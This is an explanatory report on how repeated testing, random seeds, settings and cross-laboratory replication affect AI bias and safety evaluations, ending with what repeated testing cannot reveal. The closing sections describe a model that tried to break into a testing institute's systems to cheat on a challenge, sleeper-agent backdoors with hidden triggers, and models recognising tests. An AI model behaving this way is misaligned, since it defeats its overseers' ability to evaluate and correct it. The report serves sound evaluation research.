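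The researchers also report that a single cue disagreed with the majority direction in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for sex. These figures are harder to interpret because some disagreement would occur by chance. For race, the researchers used seven sources of cues, including three lists of names, and about 34% would disagree with the majority if the directions were random. The reversals with separate confidence intervals are stronger evidence that the choice of cue matters.

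One reason for the disagreement is that models often don't infer a user's race from a cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.2 recognised more than 99% of Black users from an explicit label, but only 5% to 36% from names and under 2% from previous conversations. A test based on names may therefore find no difference because the model didn't infer race from the name. With an explicit label, a model may respond more cautiously because it has learned to be careful about race.

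Cues also change the text in other ways. OLMo 2 7B never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than any other model's. It may have been responding to grammar or vocabulary. Black users who write in that dialect would still get different advice, but the result doesn't show how the model treats Black users who write in standard English.

The choice of cue can't explain every null result, since the pain study used both labels and names and found no difference with either that remained significant after the overall correction. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that people actually use and reporting the results for each separately.

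### Answer order, batch size and sampling settings

The order of the options can affect decisions more than identity does. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions in the rankings. Measured in standard deviations, this was about twice the largest effect of race or sex on the same rankings, although chance could explain the difference.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured the effect of order in twelve models, most of which return a choice, usually with a probability, instead of text. They asked every BBQ question twice, swapping the first two answers the second time, and tested question order and batch size separately. Swapping answers changed 0% to 72.6% of choices, depending on the model and subject. Changing the question order altered only 0.52% of decisions overall, as did running the models at a fixed batch size of 16. Batch size therefore had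 little effect on these bias scores, although it changed up to 3% of choices in the least stable model.

A strong preference for one answer can look like neutrality when results are averaged over both orders. The researchers showed models two sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. Qwen3.5 9B said yes to almost every pair, so it identified the stereotypical sentence 100% of the time when it came first and 0.5% of the time when it came second. The model was hardly responding to the sentences, yet its average of about 50% looks like no preference for stereotypes. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, the same model averaged 65% and did better when the stereotypical sentence came second. An auditor who used only one order could have reached very different conclusions depending on the order and the reasoning setting.

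Settings matter even more directly in diffusion language models, which start with a block of blanks and can fill in several tokens at once, not necessarily from left to right. *Beyond Model Weights* (Saito, Oba and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models on 10,000 BBQ questions under 24 combinations of settings. The settings controlled how many tokens the model filled in at each step, how it chose them and the size of the block.

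For questions with too little information to answer, the bias score was the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of opposite ones, divided by the total number of answers. Each model's bias scores changed by more than 40% across the settings, and the order of the models from least to most biased also changed. Some scores are unreliable because the researchers excluded answers in the wrong format, which the fastest settings often produced, especially with the model Dream 7B.

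Saito and colleagues then trained the models to give less biased answers. This lowered average bias, but scores still varied considerably between settings. A developer who reduced bias at a slow setting and then switched to a faster one to save money would need to repeat the audit.

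## Retraining the model to find failures and bias that depend on the random seed

Rerunning a finished model shows how consistent that model is, but not whether its failures and biases would return if the developer trained it again. To find out, researchers train several copies that differ only in the random seed and compare them input by input. Copies with nearly the same average accuracy often disagree about particular inputs, and one copy may fail in every run on an input that another handles correctly every time. The copies' treatment of different groups can also vary much more than their accuracy.

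### How the seed changes a model

The seed sets the starting values of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the order of the training examples. Each batch of examples shifts the weights slightly, so a different order leads to a different final model. Many developers also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any one part.

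Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, and each stage can have its own seed. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so its seed mainly affects the order of the data and the starting values of any newly added weights.

Retrained copies disagree because many different sets of weights fit the training data about equally well but tend to give different predictions on borderline cases. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) compared similarly accurate models that predict reoffending. All the models agreed on nearly 70% of cases, and most disagreements were about people close to the cut-off between the two predictions.

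If two copies of a model each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% of the questions, if they make the same errors, up to 20%, if they have no errors in common. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*. On one set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was about 85%, with a standard deviation of only 0.24 percentage points between copies. Two copies still disagreed on 5.2% of the questions on average. Both were wrong on 12.3%, so they shared more than four-fifths of their errors. Across tasks, average agreement between copies ranged from about 68% to 98%.

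### Early experiments

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) retrained BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to find inputs on which a larger version does worse than a smaller one. One of their tasks was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Comparing one large and one small model would have misled them, because two copies of the same size that differed only in the fine-tuning seed gave different answers on about 8% of inputs, even though their accuracy differed by only 0.1%.

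The researchers therefore pretrained each size of model with ten seeds and fine-tuned each result five times, which gave 50 copies per size. For every input, they compared the share of large and small copies that answered correctly. The small model would do better on some inputs by luck, so as a control they also compared two mixed groups, each containing half of the large copies and half of the small ones, where any difference had to be due to chance.

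In the real comparison, the largest model's success rate was at least 40 percentage points below the smallest model's on 4.22% of inputs, compared with 0.35% in the control. Subtracting the control's rate shows that the largest model was truly worse on at least about 4% of inputs, even though its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. On the other two tasks, this minimum was lower, down to about 1%. Wrong reference answers explained some of these cases but not most, and the researchers found no obvious pattern in the rest.

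In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to bias. They pretrained 25 copies of BERT and used each one in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured how closely the program's preference for "he" or "she" correlated with the real share of men and women across 60 occupations. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed, while accuracy stayed close to 62.6%. An auditor with only one copy could have called the method nearly unbiased or strongly biased, depending on the copy.

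Extra training on text with the pronouns swapped lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26. The treated copies ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, so comparing one treated copy with an unrelated untreated one could have made the treatment appear to worsen bias. Sellam and colleagues avoided this by comparing each copy with itself before and after the extra training.

As with repeated runs, more seeds can't replace more inputs. Pretraining from scratch on the swapped text seemed to reduce bias further, with a p-value of 0.005 when accounting only for variation between seeds. The p-value rose to 0.13 when the 60 occupations were also treated as a sample.

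Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated the effects of starting weights and data order. They trained a small network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and measured the gap between its error rates for women and men. They did 50 runs varying both the starting weights and the data order, 50 varying only the weights and 50 varying only the order. Varying only the order produced about as much variation in the gap as varying both, while varying only the starting weights produced very little.

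Predictions were least stable for women with high incomes, the least common group in the data. The latest batches had the most influence, so one more pass through the same data in a carefully chosen order could shrink or widen the gap with little effect on overall accuracy.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended this work to models that write text. They studied 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model in which training had become unstable. Agreement on individual science questions was only moderate, with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With four equally popular options, that would mean the same answer on about 62% of questions.

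*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of the 410-million-parameter copies on pairs of sentences, one of which fits a stereotype. The share of pairs in which a copy preferred the stereotype varied by 3.94 percentage points overall, but by 19.44 points for stereotypes about physical appearance. Only 72 of the benchmark's 1,677 pairs concern appearance, and a score based on so few pairs would vary about five times as much as the overall score even if the seed affected every kind of bias equally. The larger figure therefore doesn't show that bias about appearance is especially sensitive to the seed. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute much of the variation in their own bias scores to unreliable benchmarks.

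The seed can also affect safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, using five seeds each time, and sent them 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models less safe with every seed, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, one copy complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%. A developer who trained one copy with each of two safety methods could easily mistake a gap that size for a difference between the methods.

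*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of seeds and group differences. It fine-tuned a speech recognition model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, with a different seed each time. On new recordings of the same kind, the six copies' word error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points. On a different set of recordings, their error rates for Black speakers, the worst-served group, differed by 4.68 points. The usual 95% interval, calculated from one copy by resampling the recordings, was only 1.76 points wide.

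Ginjala and colleagues also varied how heavily the model compressed the audio. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups and compression accounted for 8.3%, but compression mattered more for gaps by age and gender. Turning off dropout left 78% of the seed's effect on the ethnicity gap in place, which fits the earlier evidence about data order. With 960 hours of more varied recordings, the seed mattered less on most measures.

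The spread between copies shows how large a difference between two models must be before it means much. If single copies have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two independently trained copies has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. To stand out from seed variation at the 95% level, the difference must therefore exceed

1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ.

For the ethnicity gap, measured as a fraction of the overall error rate, σ was 0.108, so the threshold is 0.30. If two systems each had an overall error rate of 10%, their gaps between the best- and worst-served groups would have to differ by more than three percentage points to exceed it. The threshold is approximate because σ comes from only six copies.

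Some bias measures vary much less with the seed. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measures bias from a model's internal activity. Fine-tuning on two different datasets gave average scores 0.38 apart, while the standard deviation across three seeds was at most 0.024.

### Five loan models that are each 90% accurate

Suppose a lender trains five copies of a model and tests them on 100 past applicants whose correct decisions are known. The results are:

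| Applicants | Copies that decide correctly |
|---|---|
| 84 | All five |
| 10 | Three of five |
| 6 | None |

Each of the ten applicants in the middle row gets a wrong decision from a different pair of the five copies. Each copy belongs to four of the ten possible pairs, so it makes four of these errors plus the six that all copies share. Every copy scores 90%, but any two disagree on six applicants.

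One of the ten applicants should get a loan, but only three copies approve it, while two refuse. The lender has no reason to prefer one copy to another based on their accuracy scores. If it picks one of the two that refuse, the applicant will be refused every time they apply with the same details. A repeatability test on that copy would find a consistent failure, but only retraining would show that the failure depends on the seed.

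Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen copies agree about a person. It is calculated like the instability floor, but counts the pairs that agree. For this applicant, four of the ten pairs agree, so self-consistency is 0.4. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on resampled versions of COMPAS, a US dataset about reoffending. For nearly a quarter of the people tested, self-consistency was about 0.5, meaning the models were almost evenly split. These models differed in their training data as well as their random choices, so changing only the seed might cause less disagreement.

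### Arbitrary decisions and what an ensemble can do about them

The loan refusal is arguably arbitrary, because an equally accurate copy of the model would have approved the loan, so nothing about the applicant explains the refusal. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that calls this a "crisis of justifiability". The concern is greater in medicine. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies for each of 20 combinations of medical image set and model design, changing only the starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which the copies didn't all agree ranged from 1.2% for one blood-cell model to 50% for one breast-ultrasound model. This test is strict, because an image counts as a disagreement even if only one of the 50 copies gives a different answer.

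Lockfisch and colleagues cite Creel and Hellman's argument that isolated arbitrary decisions are not wrong in themselves unless the person has some other right to non-arbitrary treatment, which patients arguably have. Variety between models can help people, because if every lender used the same trained model, the same applicants would be refused everywhere. Arbitrariness is harder to defend when it mainly affects one group. In an income dataset that Cooper and colleagues tested, predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

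A common remedy is an ensemble, which combines the decisions of several copies of the model. In the loan example, a majority vote would get 94 of the 100 decisions right. But the example makes voting look more reliable than it is, because the majority is right in every split case. As with votes over repeated runs, the result is unreliable when the copies are closely split. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that a majority of 51 out of 101 might flip if the developer trained two more models.

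The alternative is to abstain when the copies disagree too much and let a person decide. If the lender required all five copies to agree, it would decide 90 cases automatically, 84 of them correctly, and pass ten to its staff. Lockfisch and colleagues found that abstaining generally made predictions more stable and more accurate, but it left some cases undecided.

Neither method would catch the six applicants whom every copy gets wrong. In Lockfisch and colleagues' chest X-ray tests, ensembles also kept errors that all their members shared.

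### The cost of retraining and the substitutes for it

Each MultiBERTs pretraining run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, and BERT is tiny by current standards. Developers generally train a frontier model only once at full size, and outsiders lack the data, code and computing power to train it again. A bank or hospital that uses a small prediction model can often retrain it many times and check directly whether its decisions depend on the seed.

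Researchers have to use substitutes for retraining large models. Small models take little compute to retrain, but their results may not apply to larger ones. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, disagreement between fine-tuned copies rose slightly with model size, from 7.2% to 8.6% of inputs, but in Lockfisch and colleagues' tests, disagreement fell with size when the extra size improved accuracy.

Repeating only the fine-tuning takes less compute than repeating all of training, but it misses differences that come from the pretraining seed. How much it misses depends on the task. Zhong and colleagues found that fine-tuning seeds caused two to eight times as much variance in individual answers as pretraining seeds. But *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that the pretraining seed had much more influence than the safety-training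 seed on which harmful prompts small models refused.

Instead of retraining the model, Ganesh and colleagues propose comparing versions saved at different points in a single training run. In their experiments, the fairness gap varied about as much between these versions as between separate runs. However, their networks were small and went through the same data 300 times. Large language models see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so comparing saved versions may work less well for them.

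Generating more outputs from a finished model is even easier, but it measures a different kind of variation. *SHARD* (2026), a study of safety training, generated five responses to each prompt because retraining all its models with several seeds was beyond its budget. The paper says this is no substitute for retraining.

Researchers who train several copies of a model can save others from having to do the same. Zhong and colleagues published every copy's predictions along with the models, so anyone can look for inputs whose predictions depend on the seed without training or running any models.

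## Repeating tests elsewhere and later, and what official guidance asks

A laboratory that reruns a test with a faulty prompt will usually get the same misleading result each time. A second laboratory has a better chance of noticing the fault if its staff set up the software, check the prompts and grade the outputs themselves. When government AI institutes tested models together, they traced some apparent failures to mistranslated prompts and broken internet connections. They also found that AI graders had missed some real failures. Official guidance in the US and EU favours repeated runs and reproducible results, but mostly leaves the number of runs to the tester.

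### Round-robin tests

Measurement scientists compare laboratories with a round-robin test. An organiser sends the same material to several laboratories, and each measures it several times by the same method. A statistician then separates the variation within laboratories from the variation between them. The variance of a single result from a randomly chosen laboratory is

σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r²,

where σ_r² is the variance between repeat results in one laboratory (repeatability), σ_L² is the variance between laboratories, and σ_R² is the total (reproducibility).

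Suppose three laboratories each run the same AI test five times and get average scores of 82%, 80% and 72%. Within each laboratory, the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The variance of the three averages is 28, of which run-to-run variation accounts for 2²/5 = 0.8, so the variance between laboratories (σ_L²) is 27.2. Adding the variance within laboratories (σ_r² = 4) gives a total variance of 31.2, or a standard deviation of 5.6 points. Two scores from the same laboratory would rarely differ by more than 5.5 points (2.77 × 2), but two from different laboratories could differ by 15.

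The first laboratory could not discover this by rerunning its own test. Three laboratories give only a rough estimate of σ_L, so it is more useful to find out why the third one scored lower. AI testers can copy an open-weight model exactly, whereas chemists can never be sure that two samples are identical. Any difference between laboratories testing the same copied model must therefore come from the software, hardware, settings, prompts or graders.

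### The same prompts in ten languages

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes, began joint testing in November 2024 with a pilot led by the US, UK and Singapore. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls the pilot a "proof-of-concept". According to Korea AISI, South Korea's AI safety institute, the participants tested Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. They concluded that they needed to align their methods.

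The second exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore sent two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, up to 699 prompts per language about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts, with the same settings but slightly different serving environments. An AI model and people at the institutes who knew the languages both graded the responses.

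The AI grader and the humans disagreed most about Japanese, giving different verdicts on 18.9% of responses. Of one model's responses to 400 Japanese prompts, the AI grader accepted 359 and the humans accepted 319. The humans rejected all 41 responses that the AI grader rejected, plus another 40, so the AI grader missed about half of the responses the humans rejected. Running the same grader again would probably have given a similar score, about ten percentage points higher than the humans' score.

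The human graders could see the AI grader's decisions, so their verdicts were not fully independent. They also sometimes disagreed with each other or changed their minds. But some of the AI grader's mistakes were clear. In one French test, the prompt told the model to keep the password "Delta012" secret and then asked for the password. The model answered that it couldn't reveal the password but could say that it wasn't "Delta012". The AI grader counted this as keeping the secret, even though the answer contained the password.

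Translation and differences in local law caused other problems. One Malay prompt was meant to ask the model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish, but the translator had changed it to "Helo", and the model refused because that isn't an English word. Another prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, which became the more innocent "copy" in Malay. Canadian graders pointed out that T. S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright in Canada, so a request to copy *The Waste Land* didn't test whether the model would break the law there.

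However, when a response was acceptable in English but not in another language, or the reverse, the cause in over 80% of cases was a difference in what the model wrote rather than in how people graded it. Japan's institute found that prompt injections (hidden or conflicting instructions meant to mislead a model) succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. With 251 such prompts, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, although imperfect translation could account for part of it.

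The exercise did little to measure repeatability. Singapore ran the English prompts three times and the Japanese prompts twice, and judged the results consistent enough to use a single run per language for the main figures. Vij and colleagues recommend repeating the runs in every language in future.

### When the test environment fails the agent

The third exercise tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one part in which the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open-weight models 119 hacking challenges. Each model tried each challenge ten times. On the easier set of 79, one model had mixed results across the ten attempts on 45 challenges and the other on 39, so a single run would not have reliably shown how either model performs on about half the set.

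Some failures had little to do with the models. Both models failed one challenge in all ten attempts. The researchers found in the records that an agent had tried to download a file, but its virtual machine couldn't look up the website's address. The researchers could open the file in an ordinary browser. In another challenge, the prompt called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake directly caused four failures in ten attempts.

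A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. These figures probably overstate how many failures the faults caused, because agents sometimes worked around a fault, and a weak agent might have failed anyway. An AI scan of the records flagged internet problems in nearly all of the roughly 40 hardest challenges and very few of the easy ones. The missing connection may have made those challenges hard, or agents may have tried the internet only once they were stuck. Rerunning the challenges with the connection restored would show which.

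The exercise also showed that laboratories recording only the temperature could report the same value and still be testing quite different configurations. Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score by about 39% but had little effect on the other's. The second model had two further settings, top-p and top-k, that excluded unlikely tokens, while the first could sample from all tokens. Seah and colleagues think this explains the difference.

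In the other part of the exercise, agents handled tasks involving fraud or sensitive information in nine languages. The institutes translated software tools as well as prompts, and some tools failed because a name had changed in the task but not in the code. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. More runs can't settle such disagreements, so testers need to agree on the rule before grading.

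### Why hosted models are hard to retest

Most of the models in these exercises were open-weight. With a hosted model, a second laboratory may be unable to test the same system. Four of the eight models in Sarkar's ranking were no longer available from their provider about ten weeks later. The European Open Source AI Index cites Claude Opus 3 as another model whose retirement made earlier research harder to reproduce.

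Results from an open-weight model can still be hard to reproduce if somebody else runs it. Higton, Tucker and Barrie classified sentences from British election manifestos using OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosting companies (*Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*). They found that open weights and a temperature of zero were not enough to make the results reproducible. Hosts may compress the model differently, accept shorter inputs or have software faults. Testers can reduce the problem by sending every request to one named host, or avoid it by running the model themselves.

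If a study doesn't identify its model version, nobody can tell whether different results in a repeat come from chance, a changed model or a mistake in the original. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* describes attempts to repeat published software-engineering studies, including one on finding security flaws with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that did not state the model versions. In another study, 21 of the original values fell outside the 95% intervals from the new runs, although the general trends were the same.

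### What others need in order to repeat a test

In July 2026, *Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) proposed a reporting standard for research that uses language models. The six economists who wrote it, including Lars Vilhuber of Cornell University, had models rate the tone of company filings, then examined how variation in the ratings affected statistical results calculated from them. They conclude that exact reproduction is generally impossible with proprietary models reached over the internet. Their standard covers both the article and the accompanying package of data and code.

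Other proposals cover similar ground. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ask for the exact model version, prompt, sampling settings, software and access date, along with results from several runs. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026), in *ReproEvalCard*, add the grader's settings and saved copies of any documents the system retrieved. MCML (2026), the Munich Center for Machine Learning, presents a checklist called GUIDE-LLM that also asks how researchers validated the outputs. A report on a repeated test should include at least the following:

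| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, host, date and time of the runs | The provider may change or withdraw the model |
| Prompts | Full text, including standing instructions and translations | One changed word can cause a refusal |
| Settings | Temperature, top-p, top-k, reasoning effort, length limits and tools | The same temperature can have different effects |
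| Runs | Number per input, seeds, and whether caching was off | Readers need this to estimate the noise |
| Raw outputs | Every output, with tool calls and error messages | Others can grade them again after the model has gone |
| Grader | Who or what graded, the instructions, and a check against human verdicts | A lenient grader can raise every score |
| Exclusions | Every input or run left out, with the reason | Dropping failed runs can change the result |

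Reports on hosted models will have gaps, which testers should mark as unknown. For example, *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) had several commercial models pick six numbers out of 49, calling each model 200 times. It reports that all the calls took place between 09:05 and 09:08 UTC on 1 September 2026, each in a new conversation. It gives both the model name requested and the name returned, and lists the providers' default settings as unknown. Another team couldn't restore those defaults, but would know that they might explain a different result.

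Researchers also need to decide in advance what counts as a successful repeat. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest, for instance, that the new average should fall within two standard deviations of the original. If the original accuracy was 80% with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, a repeat averaging 79% would pass and one averaging 75% would fail. But with a standard deviation of 5 points, anything from 70% to 90% would pass, so noisier studies pass more easily. It is safer to also set a fixed limit, based on how large a difference would matter in practice.

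Two sets of results can have the same average but fail on different inputs, so Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also recommend comparing the spread of results, the disagreement on individual items and any statistics calculated from the outputs.

### Voluntary guidance from NIST and the institutes

NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, which describes voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, on 30 January 2026. NIST accepted comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, the network of AI institutes was still citing this first draft.

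The draft leaves testers to choose the number of runs per input by weighing cost against uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the group that ran the agent reliability study described earlier, argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. It also asks NIST to recommend testing with reworded prompts and simulated faults, and reporting how much results vary on each task. It notes that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to act alone.

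The Princeton group uses five runs per task, which is enough to reveal many unstable tasks but too few to rule out an occasional failure on any one task. A single required number of runs would therefore suit some tests badly. NIST could instead ask testers to state the smallest failure rate that their runs were likely to detect.

In July 2026 the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, issued its own voluntary guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises outside testers to run each item several times, though it doesn't specify how many, and to report confidence intervals or a similar measure of uncertainty. It also advises them to keep full records from both the model and any AI grader, and to compare early results with published scores in case the host is serving a degraded version of the model. The guidance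 mainly covers measuring what models can do and excludes tests of how likely they are to behave in a certain way, so it offers limited help with bias audits or the search for rare harmful responses.

A broader NIST draft, AI 200-2, followed on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 6 October. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The framework is also voluntary, and NIST's summary mentions no minimum number of runs. Because each organisation designs its own assessment, two could follow the framework and still not have comparable results.

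### EU law and US medical device guidance

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The instructions for use must state the accuracy level and how the provider measured it. Under Article 13, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people where appropriate. Neither article sets a number of test runs or a maximum difference between groups.

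These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Appendix 3 of that chapter requires tests to show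 reproducibility as well as internal and external validity (sound results that also hold outside the test). The Code doesn't specify how many times to run a test, so developers have to justify their own choice.

In the US, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled medical devices comes closest to the approach in measurement science. It discusses repeatability and reproducibility, and recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals, overall and for groups defined by characteristics such as sex, age and race. It does not set one number of runs for all devices, because a suitable number depends on the device and its risks. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but many manufacturers need the agency's permission to sell a device, so they have a strong reason to follow it.

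## What repeated testing cannot reveal

An AI system can pass every repeated run and still be unsafe. It may give the same wrong answer each time, or fail only on inputs that nobody tried. It may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Some failures are too rare to show up in any practical number of runs, and others appear only in real use. Running the same test more times solves none of these problems, but other kinds of evidence can help with each.

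### Errors that every run repeats

When every run gives the same answer, a tester who doesn't know the correct answer can't tell whether the model is right or consistently wrong. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, built a test that exposes such mistakes. They edited pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a chicken a third leg or the three-striped Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked five models to count the legs or stripes. All five counted correctly on a set of unedited pictures. On the edited pictures, their average accuracy was 17%, and for birds with an extra leg it was 1%.

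Most of the wrong answers were the ones general knowledge would suggest, such as two legs for a chicken. These made up 75.7% of all answers to the edited pictures, enough to make repeated runs look fairly consistent. If a model gives this familiar answer with probability b and the correct one with probability c, two independent runs agree with probability at least b² + c². With the average values of b and c, this minimum is about 60%. The true agreement rate is probably higher, because some pictures produce the familiar answer more reliably than others, which raises the average of the squares.

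Small changes to the test would not have exposed the errors either. The researchers showed each picture at three sizes, and accuracy changed little. Asking a second model would not have helped much, since the best of the five scored only 20%. These models are old, but newer ones still make consistent errors. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on Humanity's First Exam, the Google DeepMind benchmark described earlier, imply that nearly all of its few failures there were consistent.

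The best remedy is a set of inputs with known answers. If nobody knows the answers, a paired comparison can still reveal some errors. Someone who adds a leg to a picture knows that the count should rise by one, even without counting the legs. If the model gives the same number for both pictures, at least one of its answers is wrong. The comparison can't prove that the answers are right, because it would miss a model that counts one leg too many in both pictures.

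Pairs can also help find the cause. When Vo and colleagues blanked out the background of the edited pictures, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, which suggests the background had prompted the familiar answer.

Repeated successes can also be misleading if the model has found a way around the task. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing systems. A grader that checked only the final answer could have counted a successful break-in as a solved challenge on every run. To catch this, testers have to read the record of what the model did or have another program search it. UK AISI warns that its search program may miss some cases, so it treats the cheating rates it finds as minimum figures.

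### Inputs that nobody tested

No number of runs on one input can measure the failure probability of another. Clean results on many inputs limit how high the average failure rate can be, but only for similar inputs. Most test sets aren't random samples of real use, and attackers don't choose inputs at random. UK AISI tested whether Claude models would sabotage safety research, and listed the limited number of scenarios among the weaknesses of its results.

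Hidden triggers are the hardest case. Someone who controls part of a model's training can teach it to behave normally except when a particular phrase or situation appears. The failure probability is then close to zero on ordinary inputs and close to one on inputs that contain the trigger. If the trigger is a string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, so a tester who tried a million at random would have roughly a one in 200,000 chance of finding it. Testing each of those million strings a hundred times would not improve the odds.

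Repeating a test cannot reveal a failure that occurs only on inputs the test leaves out. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove the behaviour. A tester who used only prompts dated 2023 could have run them any number of times without discovering that the models would insert flaws when the prompt said 2024.

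Later in 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that a simple classifier could use these models' internal activity to predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. The researchers built it without examples of the trigger. But it gives a warning only when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for clearing it before release. The researchers also cautioned that the signal might be so clear only because of how they had planted the behaviour. A trigger planted by someone else, or a flaw that arose by accident, could be harder to detect.

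Before release, testers can search for new failing inputs instead of repeating the old ones, and developers can check where their training data came from. Finding a trigger proves that one exists, but how strongly an unsuccessful search suggests there are none depends on how reliably the same method has found triggers that other people hid on purpose.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell from a prompt that they are in a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises one, its test results will look better than its behaviour in real use. Suppose a model never cheats when it thinks it is being tested, and otherwise cheats on 10% of tasks. If it recognises 95% of test runs, it will cheat in 0.5% of them. If it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, it will cheat on 9.5% of real tasks. Another 10,000 test runs would only give the testers a more precise estimate of the 0.5%.

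This is a practical problem for current models. UK AISI published its latest findings on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is being tested, and it can do either without changing its behaviour.

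*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic, which makes the model, similarly says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

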